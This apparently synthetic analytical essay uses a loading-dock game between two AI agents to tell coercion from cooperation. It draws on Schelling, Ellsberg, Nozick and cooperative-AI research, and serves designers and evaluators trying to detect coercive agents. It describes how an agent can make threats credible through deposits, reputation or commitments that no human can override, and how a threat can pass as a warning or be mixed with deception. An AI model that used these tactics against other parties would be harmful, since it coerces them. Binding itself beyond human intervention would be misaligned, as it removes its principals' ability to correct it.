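# Telling coercion from cooperation among AI agents

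## What is being told apart, and why is it difficult?

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents schedule meetings, review code and carry out research, and much of that work involves dealing with other agents, some of which serve other principals. One agent can change what another does through cooperation, coercion or mere influence. Agents cooperate when they act together for joint benefit, on terms that each has reason to accept without any threat. One agent coerces another when it gets the other to comply by a threat, or by force or pressure that works like a threat. It merely influences the other when it changes the other's behaviour in a way that is neither cooperative nor coercive.

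Kiener's *Coercion* traces most of the modern philosophical debate about coercion to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. AI researchers took up the subject much later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, and listed coercion among its possible downsides. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, knew of no earlier study aimed specifically at coercion between AI agents.

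### Two agents and a loading dock

Suppose two firms share a loading dock. Agent A books deliveries for one firm and agent B for the other. B holds the morning slot, and A wants it. If B keeps the slot, A's firm gets 2 and B's firm gets 6. If B gives it up and takes the afternoon slot, A's firm gets 6 and B's firm gets 3. A can also obstruct B's deliveries, for example by leaving trucks across the approach. If B keeps the slot and A obstructs, each firm gets 1.

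These numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for each side. With A's payoff first, the three outcomes are (2, 6), (6, 3) and (1, 1). One firm can pay the other in these units, as it could with money. For now, each agent wants exactly what its principal wants.

Game theory studies such situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, its subject is how interactions among rational players produce outcomes, judged by the players' own preferences. A player's best response is whatever gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If A will leave B alone, B's best response is to keep the slot, for a payoff of 6 rather than 3. If A will obstruct unless B yields, B's best response is to yield, for a payoff of 3 rather than 1.

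| | A leaves B alone | A obstructs if B keeps the slot |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps the slot | (2, 6) | (1, 1) |
| B yields the slot | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* gives the condition in symbols: uᵢ(σ*ᵢ, σ*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ, σ*₋ᵢ), where uᵢ is player i's payoff, σ*ᵢ is its equilibrium strategy, σ*₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and σᵢ is any other strategy i could choose.

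If neither agent randomises, the dock game has two equilibria. In one, A leaves B alone and B keeps the slot. In the other, A stands ready to obstruct and B yields. B cannot gain by holding out, because its payoff would drop from 3 to 1, and A already has its best payoff of 6. (Obstructing would also lower A's payoff, so B may not find the threat credible.) Equilibrium is therefore not a test for coercion, because it only requires behaviour to be stable, and giving in to a threat can be stable.

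### Five things A might say

Now A speaks before B decides. Each of the following messages gives B a reason to reconsider, and four have definite payoffs.

| What A says | If B keeps the slot | If B yields the slot |
|---|---|---|
| "Yield, or I will obstruct your deliveries." | (1, 1) | (6, 3) |
| "I will pay you 3.5 for the slot." | (2, 6) | (2.5, 6.5) |
| "Look at these figures: the afternoon suits you better." (true) | (2, 6) | (6, 7) |
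| "The dock will close for repairs whatever you do." | not specified | not specified |
| "Yield, or I will stop sharing my forecasts with you." | (2, 2) | (6, 3) |

The message about obstruction is a threat, and if B yields because of it, A has coerced B. The payment is an offer, and accepting it is cooperation. B gives up 3 by moving to the afternoon and A gains 4 by getting the morning, so any price between 3 and 4 leaves both firms better off than before. A price of 3.5 gives each a gain of 0.5.

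When A shows B the afternoon figures, it changes nothing about the dock. B had been keeping the morning slot by mistake, thinking the afternoon was worth 3 when it was worth 7. Both gain from the correction, but they have not struck a bargain. Smith and colleagues would class this as persuasion, in which the target acts differently because it has come to prefer the new action. Under the working definitions, it is mere influence. The warning about repairs is also mere influence, since it may well change B's plans but B cannot prevent the closure by yielding.

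The message about the forecasts is harder to classify. A has been sharing forecasts worth 4 to B, and B's payoff of 6 already includes them. B now gets 3 if it complies and 2 if it refuses. Under the threat to obstruct, the choice was between 3 and 1, so the pressure to comply is similar. But A proposes only to stop helping. Whether that makes B worse off depends on the baseline, the situation with which the proposal is compared. If B was entitled to the forecasts, A is threatening to take 4 away; otherwise, it is proposing to end a favour.

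### Why the payoffs do not settle it

It is hard to tell coercion from cooperation by looking only at the results and not at the messages. One difficulty is the word "cooperation" itself. *On 'cooperation'* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2018) observes that the word has several meanings across the social sciences and biology, so it is often unclear which aspect of an interaction a writer has in mind. Dafoe and colleagues have joint welfare in mind. A simple way to measure joint welfare is to add up the payoffs, but the dock example shows what goes wrong.

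A higher total payoff does not show cooperation. When B keeps the slot, the total is 2 + 6 = 8. When B yields under threat, the total rises to 6 + 3 = 9, although B loses half its payoff. A's offer of 3.5 also produces a total of 9. The slot is worth more to A than to B, so moving it to A raises the total however A gets it.

Another test could require that both sides gain. Dafoe and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that cooperation at least improves the welfare of those who cooperate, whereas coercion cannot guarantee even that. This test rules out the threat to obstruct, since B falls from 6 to 3, but it does not rule out every threat. Suppose A says, "Take 3.1 for the slot, or I will obstruct your deliveries." B takes the money and the result is (2.9, 6.1). Both firms are better off than at (2, 6), but B sold at A's price because A threatened it, when it might have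 held out for 3.9.

The philosopher Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* that coercion and exploitation can benefit everyone involved. His example is the exploited worker who is still better off than the unemployed. On his account, people cooperate when their activities interlock in the service of a common purpose and none of them undermines another's agency. Two boxers in a clinch fail the first condition, since each adjusts to the other only to frustrate him. A footballer who bullies her teammate into setting up a goal and letting her take the glory fails the second. Even if the two share the intention to score, and do score, they have not cooperated, because one bullied the other.

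That seems right about the footballers, and it also means that a shared plan does not prove cooperation. If A and B both end the day intending that A's trucks arrive in the morning, that does not show how they came to intend it. But Salomone-Sehr's condition is not enough on its own to tell coercion from cooperation. To say whether A undermined B's agency, we must already have some view of which pressures undermine agency, and such a view is most of an account of coercion.

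Definitions of coercion differ on whether the threat has to succeed. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as "efforts by an actor to get something from another through threats" or force. Suppose B defies A and A obstructs, leaving both with 1. On this definition, A engaged in coercion because it made the effort. Kiener reports that most theorists disagree, holding that A has coerced B only if B complied in order to avoid the harm. On their view, A has only attempted coercion, as it would have if B had yielded because it had already found out that the afternoon was better. The working definition used here follows the majority and requires compliance. Anyone who wants to know what A is disposed to do should count the failed attempts too.

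Deception makes the payoffs even less informative. Suppose that the afternoon is worth only 3 to B, and A falsely tells B that it is worth 7. B yields, and the outcome is (6, 3), the same as under the threat. The working definitions class the lie as mere influence, though it can still do harm. Smith and colleagues therefore sort influence by the process through which it works. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning. Deception gives the target false premises, and coercion changes the incentives attached to its options by threatening and imposing penalties. In one of their test settings, which resembles the dock example, two agents negotiate a meeting slot for their users, and one tries to get its preferred time by unfair means.

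Even these processes mix in practice. Smith and colleagues note that a threat may work better alongside a justification that helps the target rationalise giving in, and that an agent could combine deception and threats to make the target wrongly believe it has no alternative. For example, A might falsely tell B that no other dock in town has space, and then threaten to obstruct.

### The same situations and the same skills

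Coercion and cooperation also tend to occur in the same kinds of interaction. Dafoe and colleagues divide interactions by how far the parties' interests agree, from games of pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the other, to games of pure conflict, where whatever helps one hurts the other. Mixed-motive games lie between them. The dock is a mixed-motive game because A and B disagree about who should have the morning, but both would rather avoid (1, 1).

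Dafoe and colleagues point out that cooperation is impossible in pure conflict. Coercion by threat is also impossible there when there are only two players. If A threatens B, B will give in only if it prefers giving in to suffering the threatened harm. But in pure conflict A's preferences are the reverse of B's, so A would rather inflict the harm than have B give in, and it has no use for the threat. With pure common interest, A has little reason to threaten B, because B already wants what A wants. Both cooperation and coercion are possible when motives are mixed, and Dafoe and colleagues think most real situations involve either mixed motives or common interest.

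Coercion and cooperation also require the same abilities, as Dafoe and colleagues explain in their discussion of coercive capabilities. One of these is understanding the other agent. To price its offer, A must know that the morning is worth 3 more to B than the afternoon, and to choose its threat, it must know that obstruction would cost B 5. A learns both facts by studying B's business, and an agent that is good at finding one will be good at finding the other.

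Cooperation and coercion also both depend on being believed. A needs B to believe that A will pay, or that A will obstruct B. An agent that learns to negotiate where interests partly conflict has to learn to send messages that others take as honest, and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones. Dafoe and colleagues observe that coercive communication benefits from the same abilities.

The overlap is clearest with commitment, an arrangement that binds an agent to a later action it might otherwise not want to take. If B hands over the slot and waits for its 3.5, A would do better to keep the money, since 6 beats 2.5. B can foresee this, but a device that forces A to pay, such as a deposit with a third party, can make A's promise credible. The same kind of device can make A's threat credible. Once B has refused the threat, A would do better not to obstruct, since 2 beats 1, and B can foresee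 that too unless something forces A to obstruct. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes commitment devices as a natural solution to problems of trust between agents, and discusses them under the heading of threats and extortion because they can also make threats credible. It adds that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand more of the decision to the agent.

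The overlap may extend beyond these three skills. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a course page, describes essentially every capability that gives influence over others as useful for both good and ill, including the capability to punish, on which many cooperative norms depend.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared increases in cooperative skill are beneficial on balance, partly because coercive skills tend to cancel out when everyone gains them, while cooperative skills add up. This argument is about whole populations, so B may still be worse off if A has the better commitment device. They also say that the argument holds best where coercion only transfers wealth and destroys nothing.

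They also ask whether some skills favour cooperation, and suggest joint commitments, such as legal contracts, as a candidate. The dock example partly supports this. B would gladly sign a contract binding A to pay, but would never sign one binding A to obstruct. However, if A had already bound itself, on its own, to obstruct, B might sign a contract giving up the slot without payment.

So a designer cannot get rid of coercion by leaving out the skills behind it. An agent trained never to attach conditions to what it will do could not threaten to obstruct, but it also could not offer 3.5 for the slot. The designer has to shape how the agent uses its skills, which requires some way to tell which uses are coercive.

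Evaluators, who test what agents do, have the same need. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and asks for definitions and measures of the tendencies. Existing tests often measure gains. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) scores agents built on language models on how well they achieve goals that represent mutual gains with varied partners. Its protocol includes only settings in which an agent does well if and only if it can take up such gains whenever they arise.

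The dock does not meet that restriction, because A gets 6 by threatening and only 2.5 by paying. An evaluator who used the dock and scored A on its own payoff would be rewarding threats. Scoring the total payoff would not distinguish threatening from paying, since it is 9 either way, and it would give full marks to an agent in B's place that yielded whenever anyone asked. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns against confusing cooperativeness with that sort of exploitable altruism. To grade either agent properly, the evaluator has to know what A said and what would have happened to B if B had refused.

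## How does a threat work, and how does it differ from an offer or a warning?

The threat "Yield, or I will obstruct your deliveries" has five stages. First, A demands that B give up the morning slot. Second, A says it will obstruct B's deliveries if B refuses. Third, A commits itself by arranging matters so that it will have to obstruct if B refuses. Fourth, B chooses whether to yield. Fifth, A holds back if B has yielded and obstructs if B has not.

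Much of the theory of how these stages fit together comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) takes its examples from house sales, wage disputes and nuclear retaliation. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes its subject as exploiting potential force rather than applying it. For example, A can use its trucks to win the slot while they are still parked in its yard.

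A has to make B believe both the threat and a promise to hold back if B yields. Schelling observes that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. B gets 3 by yielding only if A then leaves B's afternoon deliveries alone. If B expects A to block those too, or to return next week and demand the afternoon slot, B has much less reason to yield.

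### What threats and offers cost

A gives up little when its threat succeeds, but when its promise succeeds, it has to deliver what it promised. The dock payoffs show this difference between the threat to obstruct and the offer of 3.5.

| | Threat to obstruct | Offer of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff if B complies | 6 | 2.5 |
| A's payoff if B refuses | 1 | 2 |
| When A would like to break its word | After B refuses, since 2 beats 1 | After B hands over the slot, since 6 beats 2.5 |

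If A is sure that B will comply, A does better with a threat than with an offer. If A is sure that B will refuse, an offer is safer, because A loses nothing when B turns it down.

Size also matters differently for offers and threats. A would never offer 35 for the slot, since B might accept. But if B believes the threat and yields, A loses no more by threatening to block the road for a year than by threatening to block it for a morning. Schelling concludes that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

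Promises and threats also differ in who can cancel the commitment. Schelling points out that corporations have a "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow money because it lets them bind themselves to a lender. The lender can release them from that commitment. A threat needs a commitment that the target cannot cancel, because the target would cancel it if it could. Someone inspecting a commitment device between two agents could therefore ask whether the target can switch it off and whether it would want to. These questions do not help when A has staked its reputation with B, because B cannot choose to forget what A does.

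### Deterrence and compellence

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished between deterrence, which aims to keep a target from acting, and compellence, which aims to make it act. A's demand for the slot is compellence. If B replies, "Obstruct my deliveries and I will report you to the dock's owner," B is trying to deter A.

To deter A from obstructing, B can state its condition and wait. If A never obstructs, B never has to do anything. Compellence, where A threatens B to make it move, needs a deadline, because B could otherwise keep saying that it is about to move. Alternatively, A can start obstructing now and stop when B yields. Schelling notes that a landlord removes tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force.

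A threatener that starts carrying out its threat early reduces its own payoff until the target yields, even if the threat succeeds. Suppose the dock payoffs are for a single day and the dispute covers a month. A gets 1 on each day that it obstructs B and 6 on each day after B yields, but it would get 2 every day if it left B alone. A gains overall only if B yields before four-fifths of the month has passed.

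Studies of international disputes generally find that compellence succeeds less often than deterrence. One reason is that a state under pressure can't be sure that giving something up will prevent further demands.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture Daniel Ellsberg gave in 1959, counts any use of threats to influence another's choice as coercion, including both deterrence and blackmail. Under the working definition too, B coerces A if A refrains from obstructing because B threatened to report the obstruction. Many people would disagree because A had no right to obstruct, but that objection relies on a moral baseline.

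### Making the threat credible

Without a commitment, A's threat should not move B, because B can foresee that after a refusal A will do better by not carrying it out (2 rather than 1). But A has a reason to bind itself if it thinks B will then yield. Schelling gives the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

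A can copy the bet by depositing 2 with a third party, which A forfeits if B keeps the slot and A does not obstruct. If B then refuses to yield, leaving B alone gives A 2 − 2 = 0, and obstructing gives it 1. If B sees the deposit, it will expect A to obstruct, so it will yield and get 3 instead of 1. A then gets 6 and recovers its deposit.

The deposit has the same weakness Schelling noticed in the bet. The third party gets nothing whether B yields or A obstructs, so it would accept a small fee from B to release A from the deposit. B would be better off paying any fee below 3 than giving up the slot. The deposit works only if B cannot reach the third party, or if the third party has a reputation for never renegotiating.

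Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, or put up something that it will forfeit, as A does with its deposit. It can also leave the victim unsure which action would be rational for the threatener, or it can be irrational or appear so. Schelling illustrates the last method with a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10, and who is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

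All these methods leave the final decision with the target. Schelling compares them to the "last clear chance", a doctrine in accident law concerning who was last able to prevent the accident. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop has left that chance to the other driver. Once A has bound itself, only B can prevent the obstruction. A may well say that whatever follows is B's doing, but that would be a poor defence, since A put B in that position.

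B can use commitments too, and Schelling thinks the target's best defence is to act before the threat arrives. If B has already assigned the morning to its own trucks and cannot undo this, A cannot win the slot with a threat. B could also share its losses with an insurer, or refuse to receive messages from A. B has to take these measures before A commits, because, as Schelling points out, being "out of town" when the messenger arrives does no good if A is already committed to the threat.

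If B commits to keeping the slot and A commits to obstructing before either hears from the other, they end up with payoffs of (1, 1). Both would then like to undo A's commitment, since each does better at (2, 6), but A may have pledged its reputation and be unable to back down without damaging it.

### How likely must obstruction be?

B will often be uncertain whether A can or will obstruct. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells the 1958 New York bank robbery that opens Ellsberg's lecture. A grey-haired woman handed a teller a note saying that the glass on his ledge held acid and that she would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. He gave her $3,420. For the threat to work, the teller only had to think it likely enough that she would throw the acid. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

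For the dock, let p be the probability, in B's estimation, that A will obstruct if B refuses. Yielding gives B 3. Refusing gives it 1 with probability p and 6 otherwise, for an average of 6 − 5p. B does better to yield when

3 > 6 − 5p, that is, when p > 0.6.

The threshold is what B loses by yielding, 6 − 3 = 3, divided by what it loses if A carries out the threat, 6 − 1 = 5, which gives 3/5. In Casselman's example, the victim loses nothing by resisting successfully, 20 by complying and 100 if punished, so the critical risk is 20/100, or 1/5. The worse the punishment is compared with the demand, the less believable the threat has to be.

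A therefore has a reason to ask for less. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models states that want large concessions but know that larger demands carry a greater risk of war. If A demanded only half the mornings, which would leave B worse off by 1.5, the critical risk would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

A also doesn't know whether B will yield. Suppose A has committed to obstructing B if B refuses, and let q be the probability that B yields. A gets 6 if B yields and 1 if B refuses, so it gets 1 + 5q on average. Leaving B alone would give A 2, so A does better on average by making the threat when q is above 0.2. Because A gains 4 if the threat succeeds and loses only 1 if it fails, it can benefit on average from threats that usually fail.

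But A can also offer to pay B for the slot. If B would accept 3.5, A can get 2.5 for certain, and threatening is better for A only when q is above 0.3. A designer can therefore reduce threats somewhat by making sure the agent considers paying.

Punishing threats has a larger effect. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* recommends building coalitions that punish any attempt at illegitimate threats, and notes that societies already do this by making extortion a crime. If the dock's owner fined A 2 for threatening, whether or not the threat worked, A would need q to be above 0.6. With a fine of 4 or more, no probability would be high enough. The owner would have to recognise a threat before fining A for it.

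A also does not have to commit to obstructing with certainty. *The Strategy of Conflict* has a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", and the dock example shows why A might make such a threat. Suppose A lets a random device decide, with a 0.7 probability of obstruction. Refusing then gives B an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5, which is still worse than yielding. A's own average after a refusal rises from 1 to 1.3, and A benefits from making the threat once q is above about 0.15. The weaker commitment therefore reduces A's loss if B refuses, and still gives B a reason to yield, provided that B knows the odds.

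### Threats inside a negotiation

So far B could only accept A's demand or refuse it. Agents that can pay each other might instead haggle over the price of the slot, and a threat then works by changing what happens if they fail to agree. Nash extended his earlier theory of bargaining to such cases in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each player first binds itself to a threat that it will carry out if they don't agree, and the players then bargain knowing both threats. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they would get if both carried out their threats.

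Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Nash's 1950 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* derives a solution in two ways, from axioms about the properties it should have and from a model of the negotiation. When the players can pay each other freely, the solution divides the gains from agreement equally.

The most that A and B can share is 9, which they get by moving the slot to A. If they would get dA and dB without an agreement, the gains are 9 − dA − dB. A receives dA plus half of these gains, so

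A's share = (9 + dA − dB) / 2.

If A makes no threat, the disagreement point is (2, 6), so A gets (9 + 2 − 6)/2 = 2.5 and B gets 6.5. A pays 3.5 for the slot. If A commits to obstructing B if they don't agree, the disagreement point is (1, 1), so each gets 4.5 and A pays 1.5. The threat moves 2 units from B to A even though A never carries it out.

Only the difference between dA and dB affects the division. Obstruction would lower dA by 1 and dB by 5, raising dA − dB from −4 to 0. In this model, a threat improves A's share only if carrying it out would hurt B more than A.

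Schelling holds that a threat can succeed even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, as when a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one. He and Nash make different assumptions about whether the threatener can commit to its demand as well as its punishment, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose obstruction would lower A's payoff by 10, so that the disagreement point is (−8, 1). If the two still bargain, A's share falls to (9 − 8 − 1)/2 = 0, and it would have done better not to threaten. If A can also commit to accepting nothing except the slot for free, B again has to choose between 3 and 1, so it yields and A gets 6.

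The threat may leave little trace in the agreement. An auditor who saw A buy the slot for 1.5 might be suspicious, since giving it up costs B 3. But suppose A could threaten only a minor nuisance, with a disagreement point of (1.9, 5.3). The price would then be 3.2 and the result (2.8, 6.2). Both firms would be better off than at (2, 6), as they would be after an honest sale, but B would receive 0.3 less than it would have without the threat.

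*Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both, the parties agree on a payment that leaves each better off than in the worst case. The paper looks for the difference in other factors, such as what the exchange signals to other agents.

### Would A have done it anyway?

Another way to tell threats from warnings is the purpose test, which is whether A would still do the harmful thing if neither doing it nor saying it would do it could affect B's choice. The message is a warning if A would and a threat if A would not.

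Versions of the test appear across the literature on threats. Schelling contrasts a threat that merely communicates one's incentives with the threat of an act that one "would have no incentive to perform". *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a threatener who announces a harmful action that it would "otherwise not be interested in". In the paper's example, Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. She has no other use for the advertisements, and if Bob refuses, she may waste the money only to hurt him.

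Writers on decision theory have also tried to define blackmail in online discussions. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* page lists posts spanning more than a decade, including Stuart Armstrong's "Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail". Purpose also causes problems in law. According to *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail*, blackmail is puzzling because the law rarely considers a person's motives, but the puzzling cases depend on them.

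Suppose we change the dock example so that A has nowhere else to put its trucks in the morning. If B keeps the slot, A gets 2.5 by letting them queue across the approach and 2 by sending them away. The queue leaves B with 1. A says, "If you keep the slot, my trucks will be blocking the road." A would queue whatever B thought about it, so under the test this is a warning.

B chooses between payoffs of 3 and 1, just as it did under the threat to obstruct. Only A's payoffs differ between the two cases, so B cannot distinguish them by looking at its own payoffs. Schelling would still call the second message a threat, but he notes that such a message benefits both parties if it succeeds. Here, if B yields, the payoffs to A and B rise from (2.5, 1) to (6, 3).

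An evaluator could apply the test by running A in a copy of the dock where B has already fixed its choice. Once A has made its deposit, though, it will obstruct after a refusal even though B's choice is over, because otherwise it would lose the 2. Testing A at that point would make every committed threat look like a warning. The evaluator has to test A before the deposit, to see whether A would make it if B could not respond to it.

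The same goes for any incentive that A has created for itself. Suppose A owned a spare yard and sold it so that its trucks would have to queue. Its message about the queue is now true, and A would block the road anyway. But if A sold the yard only to put pressure on B, its message is a threat presented as a warning.

The copy must also leave out other audiences. A might obstruct after a refusal so that B, or some third firm, will take its next threat seriously. Schelling describes threateners who rely on this, pointing out that carrying out one threat will make their later ones more believable. That motive doesn't make A's message a warning. The test should be whether A would cause the harm if doing so could not influence anyone's choice.

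An agent may have an independent reason to cause some of the harm it announces, but not all of it. Suppose A would queue on Mondays anyway for its own convenience, and tells B that it will block the road all week unless B gives up its slot. Keeping the slot is worth 6 to B with no queue, 5 with the Monday queue alone, and 1 with the full blockade. A's announcement is a warning about Monday and a threat about the rest of the week. B would have kept the slot for 5, so B yields because of the threat. If the Monday queue alone had reduced B's payoff to 2.5, the warning would have been enough to make B give up the slot without the threat.

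If A has made no commitment and would leave B alone after a refusal, its message is a bluff. It is still a threat under the test, because A would not obstruct B for any other reason. That seems right, since B yields to avoid a harm that A said it would cause, and A's lying does not help B.

A false warning is harder to classify. Suppose A has an empty yard but tells B that its trucks have nowhere else to go. A controls the harm and would not cause it for its own sake, so the message counts as a threat even though it looks like a warning. B, deceived about the kind of pressure it is under, thinks A has no choice and may even offer to help it find parking. If A instead lies that the owner is about to close the dock, A is not proposing to do anything, so the lie is deception but not a threat.

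**Threats that A would enjoy carrying out.** Suppose A dislikes B's firm and enjoys damaging it, so A gets 2.5 from obstructing its deliveries. The payoffs are the same as in the queue example, and A would again obstruct even with no hope of changing B's choice. The test therefore classifies "Yield, or I will obstruct" as a warning, which is hard to accept.

The answer depends partly on where A's enjoyment comes from. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, model people whose anger depends on their beliefs, and show that stated threats can then become credible commitments. An experiment in which one side could send messages in some treatments supported the model. An angry A wants to obstruct B because B has refused its demand. If A could not influence B, it would have had no reason to make the demand, so B would have refused nothing and A would not be angry. The purpose test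 then gives the intuitive answer that A has made a threat.

This reply does not work if A's dislike of B is permanent and A was going to obstruct B whether or not it wanted the slot. A is then proposing to give up something it enjoys in return for the morning slot. This is an offer compared with what A was about to do, but a threat compared with how A ought to treat B.

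## Worse off compared with what?

Philosophers have argued over double verdicts like this one since Robert Nozick published his article "Coercion" in 1969. Nozick began with a definition by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré and amended it as he found cases that it got wrong. *Coercion: Nozick*, a 2026 course handout, lists the seven conditions he ended with. In terms of the dock, A coerces B into giving up the morning slot if and only if:

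1. A threatens to bring about some consequence if B keeps the slot, and knows that it is threatening this.
2. The consequence makes keeping the slot substantially less attractive to B.
3. Part of A's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes keeping the slot less attractive to B.
4. B gives up the slot.
5. Part of B's reason for giving it up is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
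6. B knows that A has threatened it.
7. B would be worse off keeping the slot and suffering the consequence than giving up the slot and avoiding it.

Several conditions rule out particular cases. A man shouts, "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. The woman who hears him stops, but only because she thinks he is warning her about a loose rock above her. He has not coerced her, because she does not know that he threatened her (condition 6). Someone else might understand a threat, not care about it, and comply only because he would hate to upset the person who made it. He has not been coerced either, because condition 5 requires that the threatened harm move him to comply.

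Condition 3 does not require A to want B to comply. A robber who has bet a friend that his victim will refuse still coerces her if she hands over her money. Condition 7 deals with "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The person told this has a reason to stop talking, but talking unheard would leave him no worse off than keeping quiet.

Condition 3 resembles the purpose test but applies to the harm rather than the announcement. A teacher who would fail a lazy student anyway may tell him so to make him work. Nozick counts this as a warning rather than a threat, though critics doubt that the distinction is stable when the teacher speaks to change what the student does.

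If B yields to the threat to obstruct, A meets all seven conditions. The offer of 3.5 nearly meets them too. A will keep its money if B keeps the slot, A set that term to make selling more attractive than keeping the slot, and B sells to avoid missing the payment. To rule the offer out, Nozick had to say what "threatens" means in condition 1.

### Two baselines

Anderson's Stanford Encyclopedia entry on coercion shows that threats are hard to tell from offers because both have the form "I will bring about this consequence if and only if you do that". "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Only the robber makes the other person worse off than she would otherwise have been, so we need a baseline to tell the two apart.

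Anderson compares the baseline with whichever half of the proposal the target likes less. For A's proposals, this is usually the half in which B refuses. In that case, A has made a threat if B's payoff from refusing is lower than the 6 it gets from keeping the slot in the baseline. When A threatens to obstruct, B gets only 1 by refusing, so this is a threat. When A offers 3.5, B still gets 6 by refusing, so the offer is not a threat.

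When A says it will stop sharing its forecasts, r is 2, so the verdict depends on whether n is 6 (with the forecasts) or 2 (without them).

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can refer to what we predict people will do or to what they ought to do. He showed the difference with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, and who one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with the predicted baseline, in which the slave is beaten anyway, but a threat compared with the moral baseline, in which nobody beats him. It seems right to call it a threat.

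When the baselines differ, Nozick used the one the target prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline. In another of Nozick's cases, a drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 for a dose demands that the addict also do something disagreeable. If the supplier morally ought not to sell the drug at all, the addict gets no dose in the moral baseline. He prefers the predicted baseline, in which he gets his dose for $20, so the supplier has threatened him.

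If B cares only about its payoff, Nozick's rule sets n at the higher of the predicted and moral baselines. A's message about the forecasts is then a threat if B could expect A to keep sharing them, or if A owed them to B. Suppose instead that A shared them for a free trial week, which both agents knew would end today, and owes B nothing more. Both baselines are then 2, so A's message is an offer to keep sharing the forecasts in return for the slot.

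It is harder to say whether a rescuer is making a threat or an offer when he demands a large sum before pulling a drowning man out of the water. If people normally rescue the drowning, he is threatening to withhold a rescue the man could expect, but if they normally don't, he is making an offer. With a moral baseline, the answer depends on whether he has a duty to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that throwing someone overboard clearly violates her rights, but refusing her an easy rescue may not. If it does not, then on a rights-based view the rescuer could charge an exorbitant price without threatening her.

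Michael Gorr objected to Nozick's use of the target's preferences, arguing that if preferences matter when the baselines differ, they should also matter when the baselines agree. Anderson replies that customers would prefer free electricity, but a company that cuts off people who don't pay is just doing ordinary business. In the dock example, B would like A to give it 3.5 and let it keep the slot, for a payoff of 9.5. If that were the baseline, even A's offer to buy the slot would be a threat.

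### Threats mixed with offers

The predicted baseline can also lie between 2 and 6. Suppose A shares its forecasts on an unpredictable fraction s of days. B's predicted payoff from keeping the slot is then

n = 2 + 4s.

A now proposes to share every day if B yields, which gives B 3, and never to share again if B refuses, which gives B 2. This is an offer if s is 0 and a threat if s is 1. If s is 0.1, n is 2.4, so B would be better off than it expected if it yields and worse off if it refuses.

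The philosopher Hillel Steiner called such proposals "throffers". The three kinds differ in where n falls:

| Kind of proposal | Order of B's payoffs | Example from the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | c > r = n | "I will pay you 3.5 for the slot." (6.5 > 6 = 6) |
| Threat | n > c > r | "Yield, or I will obstruct your deliveries." (6 > 3 > 1) |
| Throffer | c > n > r | "Take 3.1 for the slot, or I will obstruct your deliveries." (6.1 > 6 > 1) |

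For the forecasts, c is 3, so A's proposal is a throffer when s is between 0 and 0.25 and a plain threat when s is higher.

Anderson's method counts every throffer as a threat, because refusing leaves the target below the baseline. That is right for the demand to take 3.1, but it seems harsh when s is 0.05, because A would then be threatening B with an average loss of only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 while offering it a gain of 0.8. An evaluator can report both amounts instead of forcing the case into one class.

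Another useful question is whether B would have accepted the offer without the threat. At s = 0.05, B would rather have 3 than its predicted 2.2, so it would yield even if refusing carried no penalty. But the threat still matters if B could have bargained for more without it, as it could have when A demanded the slot for 3.1.

### Frankfurt's objection

Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unreliable baseline. *Coercion: Frankfurt*, a handout from the same course, describes his example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than they normally would be and would prefer the old prices, so Nozick's rule seems to make the increase a threat, even though the merchant is only making a worse offer.

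Frankfurt suggested comparing a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the merchant, his customers could not have bought goods from him at any price. Without A, B would have had no forecasts and a payoff of 2, so A's message looks like an offer.

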